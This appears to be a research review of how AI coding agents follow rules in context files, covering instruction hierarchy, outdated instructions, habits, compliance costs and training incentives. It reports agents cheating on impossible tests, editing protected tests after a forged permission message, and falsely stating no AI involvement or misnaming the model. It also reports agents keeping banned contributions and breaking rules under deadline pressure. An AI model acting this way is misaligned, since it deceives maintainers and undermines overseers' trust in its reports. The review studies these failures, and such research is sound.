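Xu and Wu attribute this behaviour to how developers train models to rank their inputs. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the usual order, from most to least authority, as system prompt, user message, conversation history and tool output. Ranking tool output last makes an agent harder to hijack through prompt injection, in which somebody hides commands in a web page or file that the agent will read.

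The model receives the context file in a user message, but it sees the existing code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. On this account, an outdated line in the context file has the authority of an instruction, while the code that contradicts it is only information.

Xu and Wu predicted from this that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that an instruction giving the code precedence would reverse the outcome. Both predictions held. Codex followed the file more often than Claude Code, in 93.9% of choices compared with 86.4%, even though only Claude Code introduces the context file with an emphatic message that its instructions override default behaviour. This helps to rule out that message as the sole explanation for the result.

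Still, the extra sentence might work for simpler reasons. It names the exact behaviour the experiment measures, so an agent that generally follows instructions would obey it whether or not it had learned any ranking. The sentence also came before the project's rules in the same message, and Laddha and colleagues found that earlier instructions have an advantage. A more direct test would give the agent the same outdated conventions once in a context file and once in a tool's output.

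Experiments show that when instructions conflict, their source affects which one a model follows, though some sources rank equally. Huang and colleagues ran 916 sessions with nine models in which two sources gave incompatible style rules, and swapped the rules between sources to cancel out any preference for a particular rule. Context files, system prompts and user requests tied for first, followed by tool descriptions and then Skill descriptions. This supports the idea that context files carry a lot of weight. The low rank of tool descriptions is only indirect evidence about tool output, because a tool description explains how to use a tool.

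Laddha and colleagues found a much less consistent pattern among the open-weight models. When an instruction placed first in the system message conflicted with a later line, every Qwen model followed the later line in most cases, although the system message is supposed to have the most authority. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to follow such a ranking, followed the system message in most cases. That difference fits the view that the ranking comes from training, and it also means that Xu and Wu's explanation for Claude Code and Codex may not hold for every model.

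### Outdated commands and paths

Outdated lines are common in real projects. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite an automated check by Treude and Baltes, which flagged possibly outdated references to code in the context files of 23.0% of 356 repositories. Many of these references are commands or folder names. Unlike an outdated convention, a path that no longer exists causes an error when the agent tries to use it.

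Mehtiyev and colleagues took three such lines from active projects and ran Claude Code with Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on 22 bug fixes. Each task used three versions of the file, with the line left as it was, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 trajectories. How often agents acted on an outdated line depended on what it was for:

- An outdated test command affected 78 of 80 runs.
- A procedure that named an old folder affected 55 of 80.
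- An outdated location for a piece of code affected none of 84.

All three lines were in the prompt from the start. Whether an agent used a line depended on whether the task led it to need that line. Every fix for the first project ended with running the tests, so nearly every run used the test command. No task in the third project required the file whose location was wrong. Use of the procedure also depended on the task, even within a single project. Agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report described only the general area of the fault, compared with 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function.

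Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the file they had. But Sonnet 5.5 used 7.8 tool calls with the outdated test command, compared with 5.8 with the corrected one. Removing the line didn't help, because the agent then had to work out how to run the tests and again used 7.8 calls. In the project with the outdated procedure, agents had to guess the folder when the procedure was removed, and they chose the old one in 20 of 80 runs.

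More worryingly, the test command failed without appearing to, because agents piped its output through a second command that shortens it, and the shell reported only the second command's success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated line, the first check after the fix ran no tests. A checker that only looked for the documented command in the trajectory would count these runs as compliant.

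Agents usually recovered within a few calls by searching the project for the right folder. But only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path mentioned the problem in the final reply, and none corrected the context file, so the next session would start with the same wrong line. The tasks asked only for a bug fix, so this was the agents' default behavior rather than a refusal to maintain the file.

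### What remains unexplained

These experiments explain little of why agents always keep some rules and never keep others. Length and layout are the same for every rule in a file, so at most they could explain why agents keep more rules in one project than in another. Position varies from rule to rule, but the largest difference McMillan measured was about six points.

Wording is a more likely explanation. With Sonnet 5, rewording one rule moved its session rate from 71.6% to 17.3%, so some of the rules that agents never keep may be phrased in a way that works badly with that model. With Opus 5, the range across wordings was only 14 points. Wording also cannot explain the 26.2-point gap between McMillan's two tasks, because both used the same sentence.

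Conflict with the existing code doesn't explain the neglected rules either. If agents kept to the project's existing convention, Xu and Wu should have found the opposite. They used small projects and newer models than those behind the commits that Voria and colleagues studied, so the 90.1% may not hold in a large repository. But it shows that agents can follow a written rule even when all the surrounding files do the opposite.

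The rules in these experiments required only small things, such as a comment, a different way of printing messages or a particular test command. An agent could obey any of them and still finish its task, yet compliance varied with the content of the rule. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of choices overall but in fewer than half of those about storing money or handling configuration, although all the rules reached the model in the same way. This is possibly because the model has a strong default in these two areas. The files required each convention about equally often, so a model that always used its default would match the file only about half of the time.

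## Rules that match what the agent does anyway

A rule can also look effective because it matches a strong default, so that the agent would have done the same thing anyway. Telling habit from obedience requires measuring how often the agent does it without the rule, and how much the rule raises that rate.

*ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers and robots, includes some cases where a model satisfied a rule purely by coincidence. On all three boards of a Minesweeper task, one model satisfied a rule it had never seen, because it took the first safe cell in reading order and the rule happened to require that cell.

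### What coding agents do without a rule

In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), Zhu, Xu and colleagues measured the habits of coding agents directly. They built a small web service in Python and asked agents to add an endpoint, an address from which other programs can fetch data. They studied six choices the agents made, such as whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text, and their hidden tests accepted either option. In the first stage, they removed every existing endpoint so the agents had no example to copy. Two Claude models ran in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex. All four models had the same default for each choice, and 359 of 360 runs followed it.

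Without a rule or an example, agents returned IDs as numbers in 60 of 60 runs, so the rule "Return IDs as numbers" has a baseline of 100% and can't add anything. Zhu and colleagues tested the opposite rule, "Return IDs as text", in a version of the project where all the existing endpoints returned numbers. No run returned text without the rule, and all 30 did when it was in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, an uplift of 100 percentage points. Both rules would get a perfect score from anyone who looked only at the finished code, because it doesn't show what agents would have done without them.

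The baseline also depends on the project. When every existing endpoint used the option that agents don't normally choose, and the task told them to follow existing conventions, they used that option in 359 of 360 runs. A rule requiring snake_case field names therefore has a baseline of 100% in the project without endpoints and 0% in one whose endpoints all use names like `projectId`. Many context files describe conventions that are already visible in the code, and agents can follow those rules by copying the existing code.

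But agents imitated only nearby code. The new endpoint was for tasks. Agents used the unusual option in 96% of runs when the three existing task endpoints used it and the three project endpoints did not. When only the project endpoints used it, agents did so in 4% of runs. A rule can therefore still be useful if it restates a convention that the agent would otherwise see only in another part of the code.

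### 823 policies from twelve projects

Zhu and colleagues tested written rules for only two choices, while *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* covers many more kinds of rule. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, uses 12 well-known Python projects, including Django and matplotlib. Claude Opus 5 read each project's contributor documentation and extracted 1,759 rules, which the researchers call policies. Of these, 989 concerned something a checker could examine after a run, and 823 of those were mandatory.

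Claude also wrote the checkers and tested most of them on invented cases that followed the policy, broke it or fell outside its scope. Two annotators with software engineering experience reviewed 150 checkers, and their verdicts imply that about 87% of the full set correctly implement their policy. Few policies have a close equivalent in another project, and some contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages while Flask prohibits one, so no single habit can satisfy both.

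The 500 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bug reports. Besides fixing the bug, the agent had to make a commit and write a description of its pull request, the proposal to merge the change. Four models did every task in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, and under two conditions:

- In the first, the prompt gave the web address of the project's guidelines and told the agent to fetch and read them before starting.
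- In the second, the researchers put the extracted policies into one local file and told the agent to read that.

This gave 8,000 runs. The table shows compliance in OpenHands, averaged over the four models.

| Category | Policies | Agent must find them | Supplied in a file | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git and commit conventions | 40 | 63.4% | 90.1% | 26.7 |
| Pull request and release metadata | 57 | 39.6% | 58.9% | 19.3 |
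| Code and quality | 35 | 41.5% | 54.4% | 12.9 |
| AI-assisted contributions | 37 | 20.6% | 30.7% | 10.1 |
| Tests and test style | 160 | 71.0% | 74.6% | 3.6 |
| Language and framework style | 163 | 84.2% | 85.9% | 1.7 |
| Documentation | 224 | 62.2% | 62.6% | 0.4 |
| Specialised changes | 107 | 72.8% | 69.3% | −3.5 |

If the first condition serves as a rough baseline, the last column estimates the uplift.

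### Habit, missing information and rules that telling barely helps

Agents usually followed policies on language and framework style even without the policy file, and supplying it barely raised compliance. A typical policy forbids raising Python's bare `Exception` class, which good Python programmers avoid anyway. The researchers conclude that models satisfy such policies by default because they learned from conventional code. That explains the 84.2% compliance without the file, but not why supplying it removed only about a ninth of the violations. Where an agent's habit differed from the project's style, a written policy seems to have done little, although faulty checkers may account for some of the remaining violations.

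Git conventions are different, because the agents mostly violated them for lack of information. Django wants commit messages in the past tense with a full stop at the end, while most projects want the imperative and no full stop. An agent can't infer Django's rule from general practice, but can easily follow it once the rule is in its instructions. Giving the agents the policies removed nearly three quarters of the violations.

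In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for tools that agents almost never used unless the context file mentioned them. Agents used `uv`, a program that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05. Part of the gap may come from differences between projects, since a team that mentions `uv` probably also uses it.

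Telling agents about the policies on AI-assisted contributions, such as requirements to disclose which AI tools the contributor used, helped much less. Even with the file, agents complied in only 30.7% of cases. The figure is low partly because 18 of the 823 checkers, most of them in this category, concern policies that an agent working alone can't honestly satisfy, such as certifying that a person has read and understood the change. OpenHands agents also have a standing instruction to disclose AI involvement in text posted for people to read, so they had some prompting with or without the file. In mini-SWE-agent, which lacks that instruction, compliance rose from 15.3% to 26.6%.

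The other categories are harder to interpret. Release metadata falls between the git and AI policies. The file helped, but agents still broke about two fifths of the applicable policies. For code and quality, the checkers could reach a verdict in only 28% of the cases where a policy applied. The remaining cases often required a full test run. The drop for specialised changes is based on about 250 verdicts per condition and could be due to chance.

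The two conditions also don't cover the same cases. Policies on release metadata applied more often when agents had the file (51.8% of them, compared with 37.5% without it), probably because agents that knew a project required a release note wrote one, which triggered the policies on how to write it. An agent that does less can therefore have a higher compliance rate. In one example from the researchers, a one-line commit triggers 6 policies and complies with all of them, while a fuller submission triggers 24 and complies with 23.

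### How many agents read the policies

The first condition isn't a true baseline, because the prompt told agents to read the guidelines. Agents tried to fetch them in 28.9% of runs and obtained any policy text in only 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the harness cut off long output or the agent mishandled the page's characters. When the policies were in a local file, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs.

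These averages hide large differences between models. In OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Luna obtained policy text in 43.2% of first-condition runs, so its baseline is badly contaminated. Gemini 3.7 Flash obtained it in 1.0%, which makes its first condition close to a real baseline:

- without the policies, in nearly every run, it complied in 56.3% of cases;
- with the policies in a file, which it opened in 98.6% of runs, it complied in 66.8%;
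- the uplift was therefore 10.5 percentage points.

So the rate without the policies was about five sixths of the rate with them. General habit may not explain all of that 56.3%. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* points out that models probably know the SWE-bench projects from training, so Gemini may have remembered some of Django's conventions. It could also have imitated the code it was editing.

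In mini-SWE-agent, Kimi K2.5 opened the policy file in only 42.6% of runs, and its compliance rose by 1.0 point. In OpenHands, it opened the file in 91.4% of runs, and its compliance rose by 5.2 points. The harnesses differ in other ways, but some of the apparent failure to follow policies came from not reading them. A context file that loads automatically avoids this problem.

Supplying the policies raised compliance by 8.75 points across all models and both harnesses. The share of bugs fixed fell by only 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent and 0.8 in OpenHands.

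The effect of knowing the policies may be larger than 8.75 points. Some agents had already read them in the first condition, which shrinks the difference. Imprecise checkers may shrink it too, because 529 of the 823 only approximate their policy, for instance by recognising the past tense from the ending "-ed" and a list of irregular verbs. On the 294 exact checkers, the gain was larger for every combination of model and harness. For Gemini in OpenHands, it was 16.5 points, compared with 10.5 on all checkers. The models were mostly the smaller, cheaper ones in their families, and the strongest current models might respond differently.

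### What the overall rate conceals

Agents in OpenHands followed 58.2% of applicable policies in the first condition, but that figure depends heavily on the mix of policies. About a third of all verdicts were on language and framework style, and without them the rate would be about 46%. If a project fills its context file with ordinary style rules, its agent will therefore seem more obedient than one whose file lists only rules specific to the project.

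The 37 policies on AI-assisted contributions made up under 5% of the total but accounted for about 39% of all violations in that condition. The 39% figure comes from multiplying each category's failure rate by its number of verdicts.

In successful runs, 50.3% of violations were in the trajectory. The researchers give running the test suite before committing as an example of a trajectory rule, but they also count rules about disclosing how the work was produced. Given how often agents broke the AI policies, missing disclosures probably make up much of that 50.3%, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents skip their tests.

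### Where the habits come from

Some habits probably come from the code that models learn from. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) asked models to solve hundreds of varied Python tasks with external libraries. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, mostly well-established ones. A rule that prescribes a newer or less common library therefore probably has a low baseline. The invented rule to use `httpx` instead of the older, better-known `requests` is probably an example.

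Agents may favor a default because it is direct as well as because it is common. Zhu and colleagues observe that all six defaults in their experiment were the most direct way to write the code. Returning an ID as text requires a conversion, and putting a reply inside a `data` field requires a wrapper. Agents left out the conversion and the wrapper when they had no reason to add them.

Later training can also add habits. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) attributes some of them to the demonstrations that models learn to imitate, whose writers tend to give tidy, conventional answers. The benchmark has 1,012 questions with instructions that go against such conventions, such as writing code without comments or giving advice without lists or paragraph breaks. On the English questions, models scored between 62% and 86% on leaving out comments, but between 16% and 73% on unusual formatting. These scores are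 out of date because the models are from 2025. The cause is also inferred from how people prepare training data, and testing it directly would mean training the same model with and without the conventional demonstrations.

### When a habit beats a written rule

A strong habit can override an explicit instruction. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) gave models programming tasks with several requirements each. The models never failed the ordinary requirements on programming language and output format. But when one task prohibited writing a web page's styling directly into its elements, 19 of 21 answers did it anyway. In another task, 17 of 21 answers broke a requirement to use CSS Modules, which keep styling in separate files. This second result is weak evidence of habit, because the task also required a single output file, so no answer could satisfy both requirements.

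An agent's habits can also override a project's conventions when no rule mentions those conventions. Zhu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment in four real projects. For error handling, agents matched the surrounding code in all 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify. They were less consistent about the `data` wrapper. In one Go project, the existing code for the same resource wrapped every reply, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the wrapper out in all 30 runs, while GPT-6 Sol included it in all 30.

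A written rule was enough to change this. When the researchers removed the wrapper from the Go project's existing code and put a rule requiring it in CLAUDE.md, Sonnet added it in all 15 runs. Across the four projects and both models, the rule raised the number of runs that used the wrapper and passed the tests from 0 to 117 out of 120. In the earlier experiments on the small Python service, the rule included a statement that it took precedence over existing code, which few instructions in real context files do. But the outdated files in Xu and Wu's experiment had no such statement, and agents still usually followed them.

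Habit is a better explanation for the rules that agents always keep than for those they never keep. Half of the rules that Voria and colleagues checked concern naming, coding style and other implementation details, and in SWE-CC agents satisfied most policies of that kind whether or not they had the file. But when a clear rule requires agents to write code differently from how they usually do, they usually follow the rule. The policies that agents in SWE-CC most often broke with the file available required something besides working code, such as a release note or a statement that an AI had done the work.

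## Cheap rules, costly rules and rules that ask the agent to give up work

A statement that an AI wrote a change takes one line, yet without a reminder, the agents that Yang and colleagues tested made a correct one in only 17% to 40% of the runs that required it. Coding agents will, however, run a slow test suite several times in one session, so they don't simply neglect the rules that take the most work. Obeying a rule can burden an agent in several ways, and these don't all have the same effect on whether it complies.

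### What obeying takes

The least demanding rules require only a few extra tokens. A commit message in the form `fix(login): reject expired tokens` is about as long as any other, and using `httpx` instead of `requests` changes a few words of code.

Other rules require more tool calls and time. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code on opshin, a compiler whose full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Without a context file, the agent started that suite an average of 3.67 times per session. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the effect of whole context files, using four agents and 138 tasks from projects that had their own context files. The developers' files added 3.34 steps per task and raised the price of a session by about 19%, averaged over the four agents. Model-written files raised it by 23% on the same tasks and by 20% on a set of SWE-bench tasks. Neither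 kind of file significantly changed the share of tasks solved.

Following a rule can also make an agent less likely to finish its task. The pilot study *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles* (2025) called this effect the "cost of compliance". In one of its scenarios, a rule blocked the direct route but left a simple detour, and success fell from 80% to 14%. Current models would probably lose less, but when an operator limits spending, the extra work of following a rule leaves less of the budget for the task. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) didn't study rule-following, but in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* they capped the tokens that an agent could use to repair short Python programs, and success fell from 73.5% to 53.5%.

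Finally, some rules require the agent to submit nothing. For example, some open-source projects ban contributions written by AI. An agent that obeys such a ban can stop at once, so it uses hardly any tokens, but it gives up the entire result.

### The six rules by cost and reward

The six invented rules differ in how much effort they take to follow and in whether following them helps the agent earn the task reward, which usually depends on passing hidden tests.

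| | Obeying helps to pass the tests | Obeying makes no difference or hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 1. Use snake_case names | 2. Format commit messages; 3. Use `httpx`, not `requests` |
| Costly | 4. Run `make test` before finishing; 5. Don't edit generated files | 6. Ask before deleting a file |

These placements come from reasoning about how such tests work, and some depend on the project. Rule 1 helps a little because tests in a snake_case project will call `load_user`, not `loadUser`. Rule 2 makes no difference because tests don't check commit messages. Rule 3 usually makes no difference either, but it can hurt if a test replaces `requests` with a stand-in to avoid using the network.

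Rule 4 takes time, but it exposes mistakes while the agent can still fix them. Rule 5 adds work only when the task requires a change to generated code, because the agent then has to find the generator's input and run the generator again. Obeying rule 5 helps if the test procedure regenerates the files, because that would erase a manual edit. If it doesn't, a manual edit passes and rule 5 belongs in the right-hand column.

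Rule 6 is the awkward one because asking the user a question ends the agent's turn. If nobody is there to answer, the tests run on an unfinished task. A ban on AI contributions is the extreme case of this problem, since an agent that obeys it can't pass any test of its fix.

### A benchmark with both kinds of rule

Yang and colleagues built RepoComplianceBench, published in July 2026, from the rules on AI use that open-source communities have written for contributors. They coded 455 such rules from 102 communities and selected 106 issues in 49 repositories. Each issue tests one of four types of rule:

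- Refuse: the project does not accept AI contributions.
- Disclose: the contributor must say that an AI helped.
- Verify: the contributor must run certain checks before submitting.
- Handoff: a person must do a particular step, such as opening the pull request.

The agent received the project as it stood before the fix, with a description of the issue. It had to commit a fix and write a pull request description. Yang and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses: DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex.

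In the first of four conditions, the agent worked unaided in the unchanged repository. In the second, AGENTS.md included a reminder that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's policy, but didn't say what the policy was. In the third, AGENTS.md quoted the rule. The fourth continued each unaided session that had broken the rule, giving the agent one message that named the clause it had violated and a chance to correct its submission.

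Under the strict scoring, an agent complied with a ban only if it said it was declining because of the policy. GPT-5.3-Codex produced no contribution in 19 runs, but none counted as a refusal because it had failed or abandoned the task in all of them. A disclosure had to name the company whose model was actually running, and a handoff required the agent to pass the step to a person.

| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
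|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose, unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclose, reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| Disclose, rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Disclose, after feedback | 81% (17 of 23) | 55% (11 of 25) | 96% (18 of 19) | 97% (18 of 19) |
| Refuse, unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse, reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Refuse, rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Refuse, after feedback | 13% (4 of 27) | 7% (2 of 30) | 0% (0 of 30) | 23% (7 of 30) |
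| Handoff, unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Handoff, after feedback | 33% (3 of 9) | 0% (0 of 9) | 0% (0 of 9) | 0% (0 of 10) |

The percentages after feedback include runs that had already complied unaided. The figures in brackets count only runs that complied after receiving feedback. With GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, 55% of all runs ended with a correct disclosure, but feedback fixed only 11 of the 25 runs (44%) that had lacked one.

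How much a rule demands can't explain most of the unaided failures, because the agents hadn't read the rules. In projects where the rule didn't load automatically, agents opened the policy file in only 3.5% of unaided runs. In 242 of the 248 runs that broke a rule, the agent had never opened the file.

Some disclosure failures can't be explained by effort either, because a true statement would have been no longer than the false one. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, and agents sometimes ticked a box in the project's template stating that no AI had been involved. Yang and colleagues point out that the harness has access to the name of the running model and could fill it in automatically.

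### Extending work and undoing it

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist instructions that reverse it. The feedback results fit this conclusion well. Across the four agents, one message led them to fix 64 of 86 missing or false disclosures (74%), while a message of the same kind at the same point in the session led them to withdraw only 13 of 117 banned contributions (11%). The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that agents never refused under any condition, which the paper's results contradict.

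But having to discard finished work explains the quoted-rule condition less well. The prompt included the ban from the start, so agents could obey it without undoing anything. If discarding work were the obstacle, they should have refused more often than after feedback, but they refused less often, in only 3 of 116 runs. The comparison isn't clean, since a direct message about a violation is more forceful than a line in a file. Still, it suggests that agents tend to avoid ending a session without a result, whether or not they have already produced one.

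Agents delete code readily enough when they are replacing it, as Codex did when it rewrote projects to match outdated context files in Xu and Wu's experiment. So "undo" is too broad a term for what agents resist.

Agents do not always follow a rule that adds a step, even when it is quoted to them. Quoting the disclosure rule did not improve DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compliance (20%, against 23% unaided), and quoting the rules on required checks barely changed how often any agent ran those checks. Only the feedback message produced a consistent difference between rules that add a step and rules that ask the agent to give up work.

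The small samples limit what else one can conclude. Seeing no refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%, at which the chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.116)³⁰, or 2.5%. For the handoff results, 0 of 9 is compatible with a rate of up to 33.6%. The main contrast still holds, because Sonnet 4.6 disclosed in 23 of 30 runs with the rule quoted and refused in 0 of 30. But the small samples do undermine Yang and colleagues' further claim that stronger models resist withdrawal more. They compare GPT-5.5, which withdrew 0 of 30 contributions, with GPT-5.3-Codex, which withdrew 2 of 30 in the same harness. Two equally resistant models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

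### Whether the user's request should win

In the refusal tests, the agent may have been right to write the fix the user asked for, even though a text in the repository said that the project doesn't want one from an AI. The user might want the fix for a private copy, which a ban on contributions doesn't prohibit. The benchmark never sent anything to the real projects and treated the commit and the description as a stand-in for submission. An agent that wrote the fix and warned the user about the ban would have served both the user and the project reasonably well, but it would have failed the test.

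The usual ranking of instruction sources also makes it easier for a user's request to prevail over a ban. A policy that the agent finds in a file counts only as tool output. A ban quoted in AGENTS.md ranks higher, but in the tests by Huang and colleagues it ranked no higher than the user's request, so a specific request for a fix could still prevail. Yang and colleagues say that a community's rule must sometimes override the user's request.

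The feedback condition should help to separate the two readings, because once the conversation includes a request to withdraw, the agent can obey the project without disobeying the latest request. GPT-5.5 still kept its contribution in all 30 runs, which counts against the more charitable reading. How strongly it counts depends on the wording of the message, which the paper describes in one place as a request to fix the submission and in another as a request to withdraw it. An agent told to "fix" a submission might reasonably amend and keep it.

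Agents can obey a rule even when it makes success impossible. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven repair tasks in which one test contradicted the program's correct behaviour, so no honest fix could pass. The system prompt prohibited changes to the tests, but some runs included a forged message giving permission to change them. In the 150 runs without that message, no agent edited a protected test.

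Several things made obedience easier than in RepoComplianceBench. The prohibition was in the system prompt, which has the highest rank, and the prompt listed stopping and escalating to a human among the permitted actions. The agents also learned at the start that the tests were impossible to satisfy, and there was a real bug they could fix, so they could still complete some work. Any of these could account for the difference. The result does show that agents don't always break a rule to avoid failing a task.

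Earlier models did worse on such tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the source of Zhang's tasks, reported that frontier models frequently cheated and that stronger models generally cheated more. Zhang used newer models and different prompts, so the improvement could come from either.

### Costly work that agents do anyway

Extra work alone doesn't stop agents from following instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents run more tests, search more and read more files when a context file is present. Agents also use tools that the file names, such as `uv`, but this is weaker evidence because `uv` doesn't necessarily take more work than another package manager. With developers' context files, GPT-5.2 also used 20% more reasoning tokens, which a model generates to work through a problem before it acts. The extra work didn't significantly improve the agents' results.

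*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same effect for single instructions. Asking for alternative solutions, deeper analysis or unusually strong certainty can increase reasoning or checking without a matching gain in success. Lengthening a prompt only by restating the task did not have this effect, so the instruction's content matters, not just its length.

Agents sometimes even break rules that would have saved them work. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) describes an agent that was told to run a particular test file once. The agent ran it, saw all 38 tests pass, and ran it again. The second run took only a quarter of a second, so it hardly mattered in practice.

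*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme case of unnecessary work. The researchers gave Codex and Claude Code 60 Java programs that were already clean: 50 short algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects. Another language model played a user who asked for more refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) for ten turns, never saying what to change or why. Across five models, the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

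Nearly all the improvement in code quality came in the first turn. But on the short algorithms, the lines a model changed before it first stopped totaled, on average, 8 to 31 times the length of the original program. Agents also removed their own work. For each program, GPT-5.4 deleted an average of 13 elements, such as methods, that it had added in earlier turns.

Agents also resumed editing after they had stopped. On the algorithms, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged after about three turns, earlier than any other model. In the remaining turns, it changed lines amounting to 6.7 times the original program. Jiang and colleagues also counted replies in which an agent said that no more changes were needed but edited the code in the same turn. On the student projects, Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no more changes were needed.

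The 71.7% probably overstates the contradiction. Jiang and colleagues used a keyword search to find statements about stopping. By their accuracy figures, the search flagged roughly 600 of the 3,000 turns, and the agent had made no edit in 430 of those. They count the other 170 or so both as search errors and as contradictions by the agents. But a reply such as "I renamed two variables, and nothing else needs changing" could trigger the search without contradicting anything.

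The agents also had no standing instruction to stop. The user asked again in every turn, so an agent that resumed editing was following the latest message. The study therefore fits the view that agents give great weight to a user's current request, even when they judge the code to be finished. It shows that agents will do a lot of useless work when asked, but not how they would treat a written rule against unnecessary edits.

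### The same rule at different costs

Disclosure and refusal rules differ in far more than the effort they require, because only the disclosure rule is compatible with the user's request. A direct test would keep a rule's wording fixed and change only how much time or effort it takes to obey. For rule 4, an experimenter could leave "Run the tests with `make test` before you finish" in the file and make the tests take two seconds in some runs and ten minutes in others. No published experiment on coding agents appears to have done this.

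Zhang ran a similar experiment, but varied how easy it was to break the rule. Some agents could change files only by writing a formal patch, while others had a full command line and a text editor. Without the forged permission, no agent edited the tests with either set of tools. With the forged permission, GPT-5.6 Sol edited them in 0 of 7 runs with the patch tool and 2 of 7 with the command line and editor. That difference could easily be chance, and Zhang notes that the command line and editor also gave the agent more abilities in general.

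The context file for opshin, a project in Khatri's study, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per session with that file in the prompt, 3.67 times without it, and 1.67 times when it could look up the same text as needed. Khatri noticed this only after the fact, in four tasks from that one project, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, a team that requires a full test run may be discouraging it by warning that the run is slow.

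Experiments outside programming have kept a rule fixed and varied the pressure to break it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) had twelve models recommend a vendor for an office purchase. A regulation required the vendor to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, while the cheapest uncertified vendor charged $2,800 and delivered in two. When the prompt stated the regulation as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

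The stated penalty for breaking the rule mattered more than the price of obeying it. When Okamoto and colleagues added that a fine of $2,400 was possible but unlikely, compliance by Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. With a large and likely fine, compliance returned to 100%. With a small fine, that model seems to have treated the rule as a price rather than a prohibition, though five of the twelve models still complied every time. Few context files attach a penalty to a rule, so this effect may be rare in coding.

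Deadlines are more relevant to programmers. When the prompt described the regulation neutrally and kept the same small fine, an urgent deadline from the user cut every model's compliance to 9% or less. The certified vendors were slow, so the deadline made the regulation harder to obey without changing its text. But the deadline was also a demand from the user. The difficulty of obeying and the user's authority therefore changed together, as they do when a project's ban conflicts with a request for a fix.

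Two other studies have the same problem. In *Agentic Pressure*, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026) gave agents strict rules, such as a ban on air travel, and tasks that they couldn't complete, or couldn't complete efficiently, without breaking those rules. GPT-4o's adherence fell from 71.1% under low pressure to 54.5% under high pressure, which combined dwindling resources, failing tools and urgent users. In a case described in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), an agent with no permitted route refused politely when the request was calm and broke the rule when it was urgent. Obeying was equally difficult in both versions, so the urgency made the difference.

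An experiment on rule 4 could avoid this problem by keeping the user's message identical and slowing down only the tests. Nabi and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant sentence to a capped agent's prompt raised its success by 7.2 percentage points, so any added line can change what an agent achieves. The experiment would therefore also need control runs with a neutral line of the same length in place of the rule. If agents with the rule ran the tests less often as the tests became slower, the extra time needed to obey would be the cause.

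## How rewarding task completion changes rule-following

How carefully an agent follows a rule may depend on what earned it reward during training. Reinforcement learning makes the behaviour in a model's higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the score comes only from hidden tests, obeying a rule becomes more common when attempts that obey it pass more often than attempts that don't, and less common when they pass less often. Some simple algebra shows how strong this effect is, and why it could leave an agent always following some rules and never following others.

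### The direction and strength of the push

Let p be the probability that the agent obeys a given rule in one training attempt. Attempts that obey it earn an average reward of R₁, and attempts that don't earn R₀. Call the difference D = R₁ − R₀. The average reward over all attempts is

J = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀ = R₀ + pD.

Training can't set p directly, because p depends on the model's internal numbers. The simplest approach replaces all of those with a single number θ, the log-odds of obeying, which is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero when p is 50%, positive when the agent is more likely to obey than not, and negative otherwise. A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. If R₁ and R₀ stay fixed, the gradient of the average reward (how fast it rises as θ rises) is therefore

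dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)D.

Each training update changes θ by this gradient times a step size. The sign of D sets the direction of the change, and the factor p(1 − p) affects only its speed. This factor is 0.25 when the agent obeys half the time and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. So while D stays positive, every update raises p, but by less and less as p nears 100%. If D stays negative, p falls towards 0% in the same way. Unless D is zero, p never settles at a rate in between.

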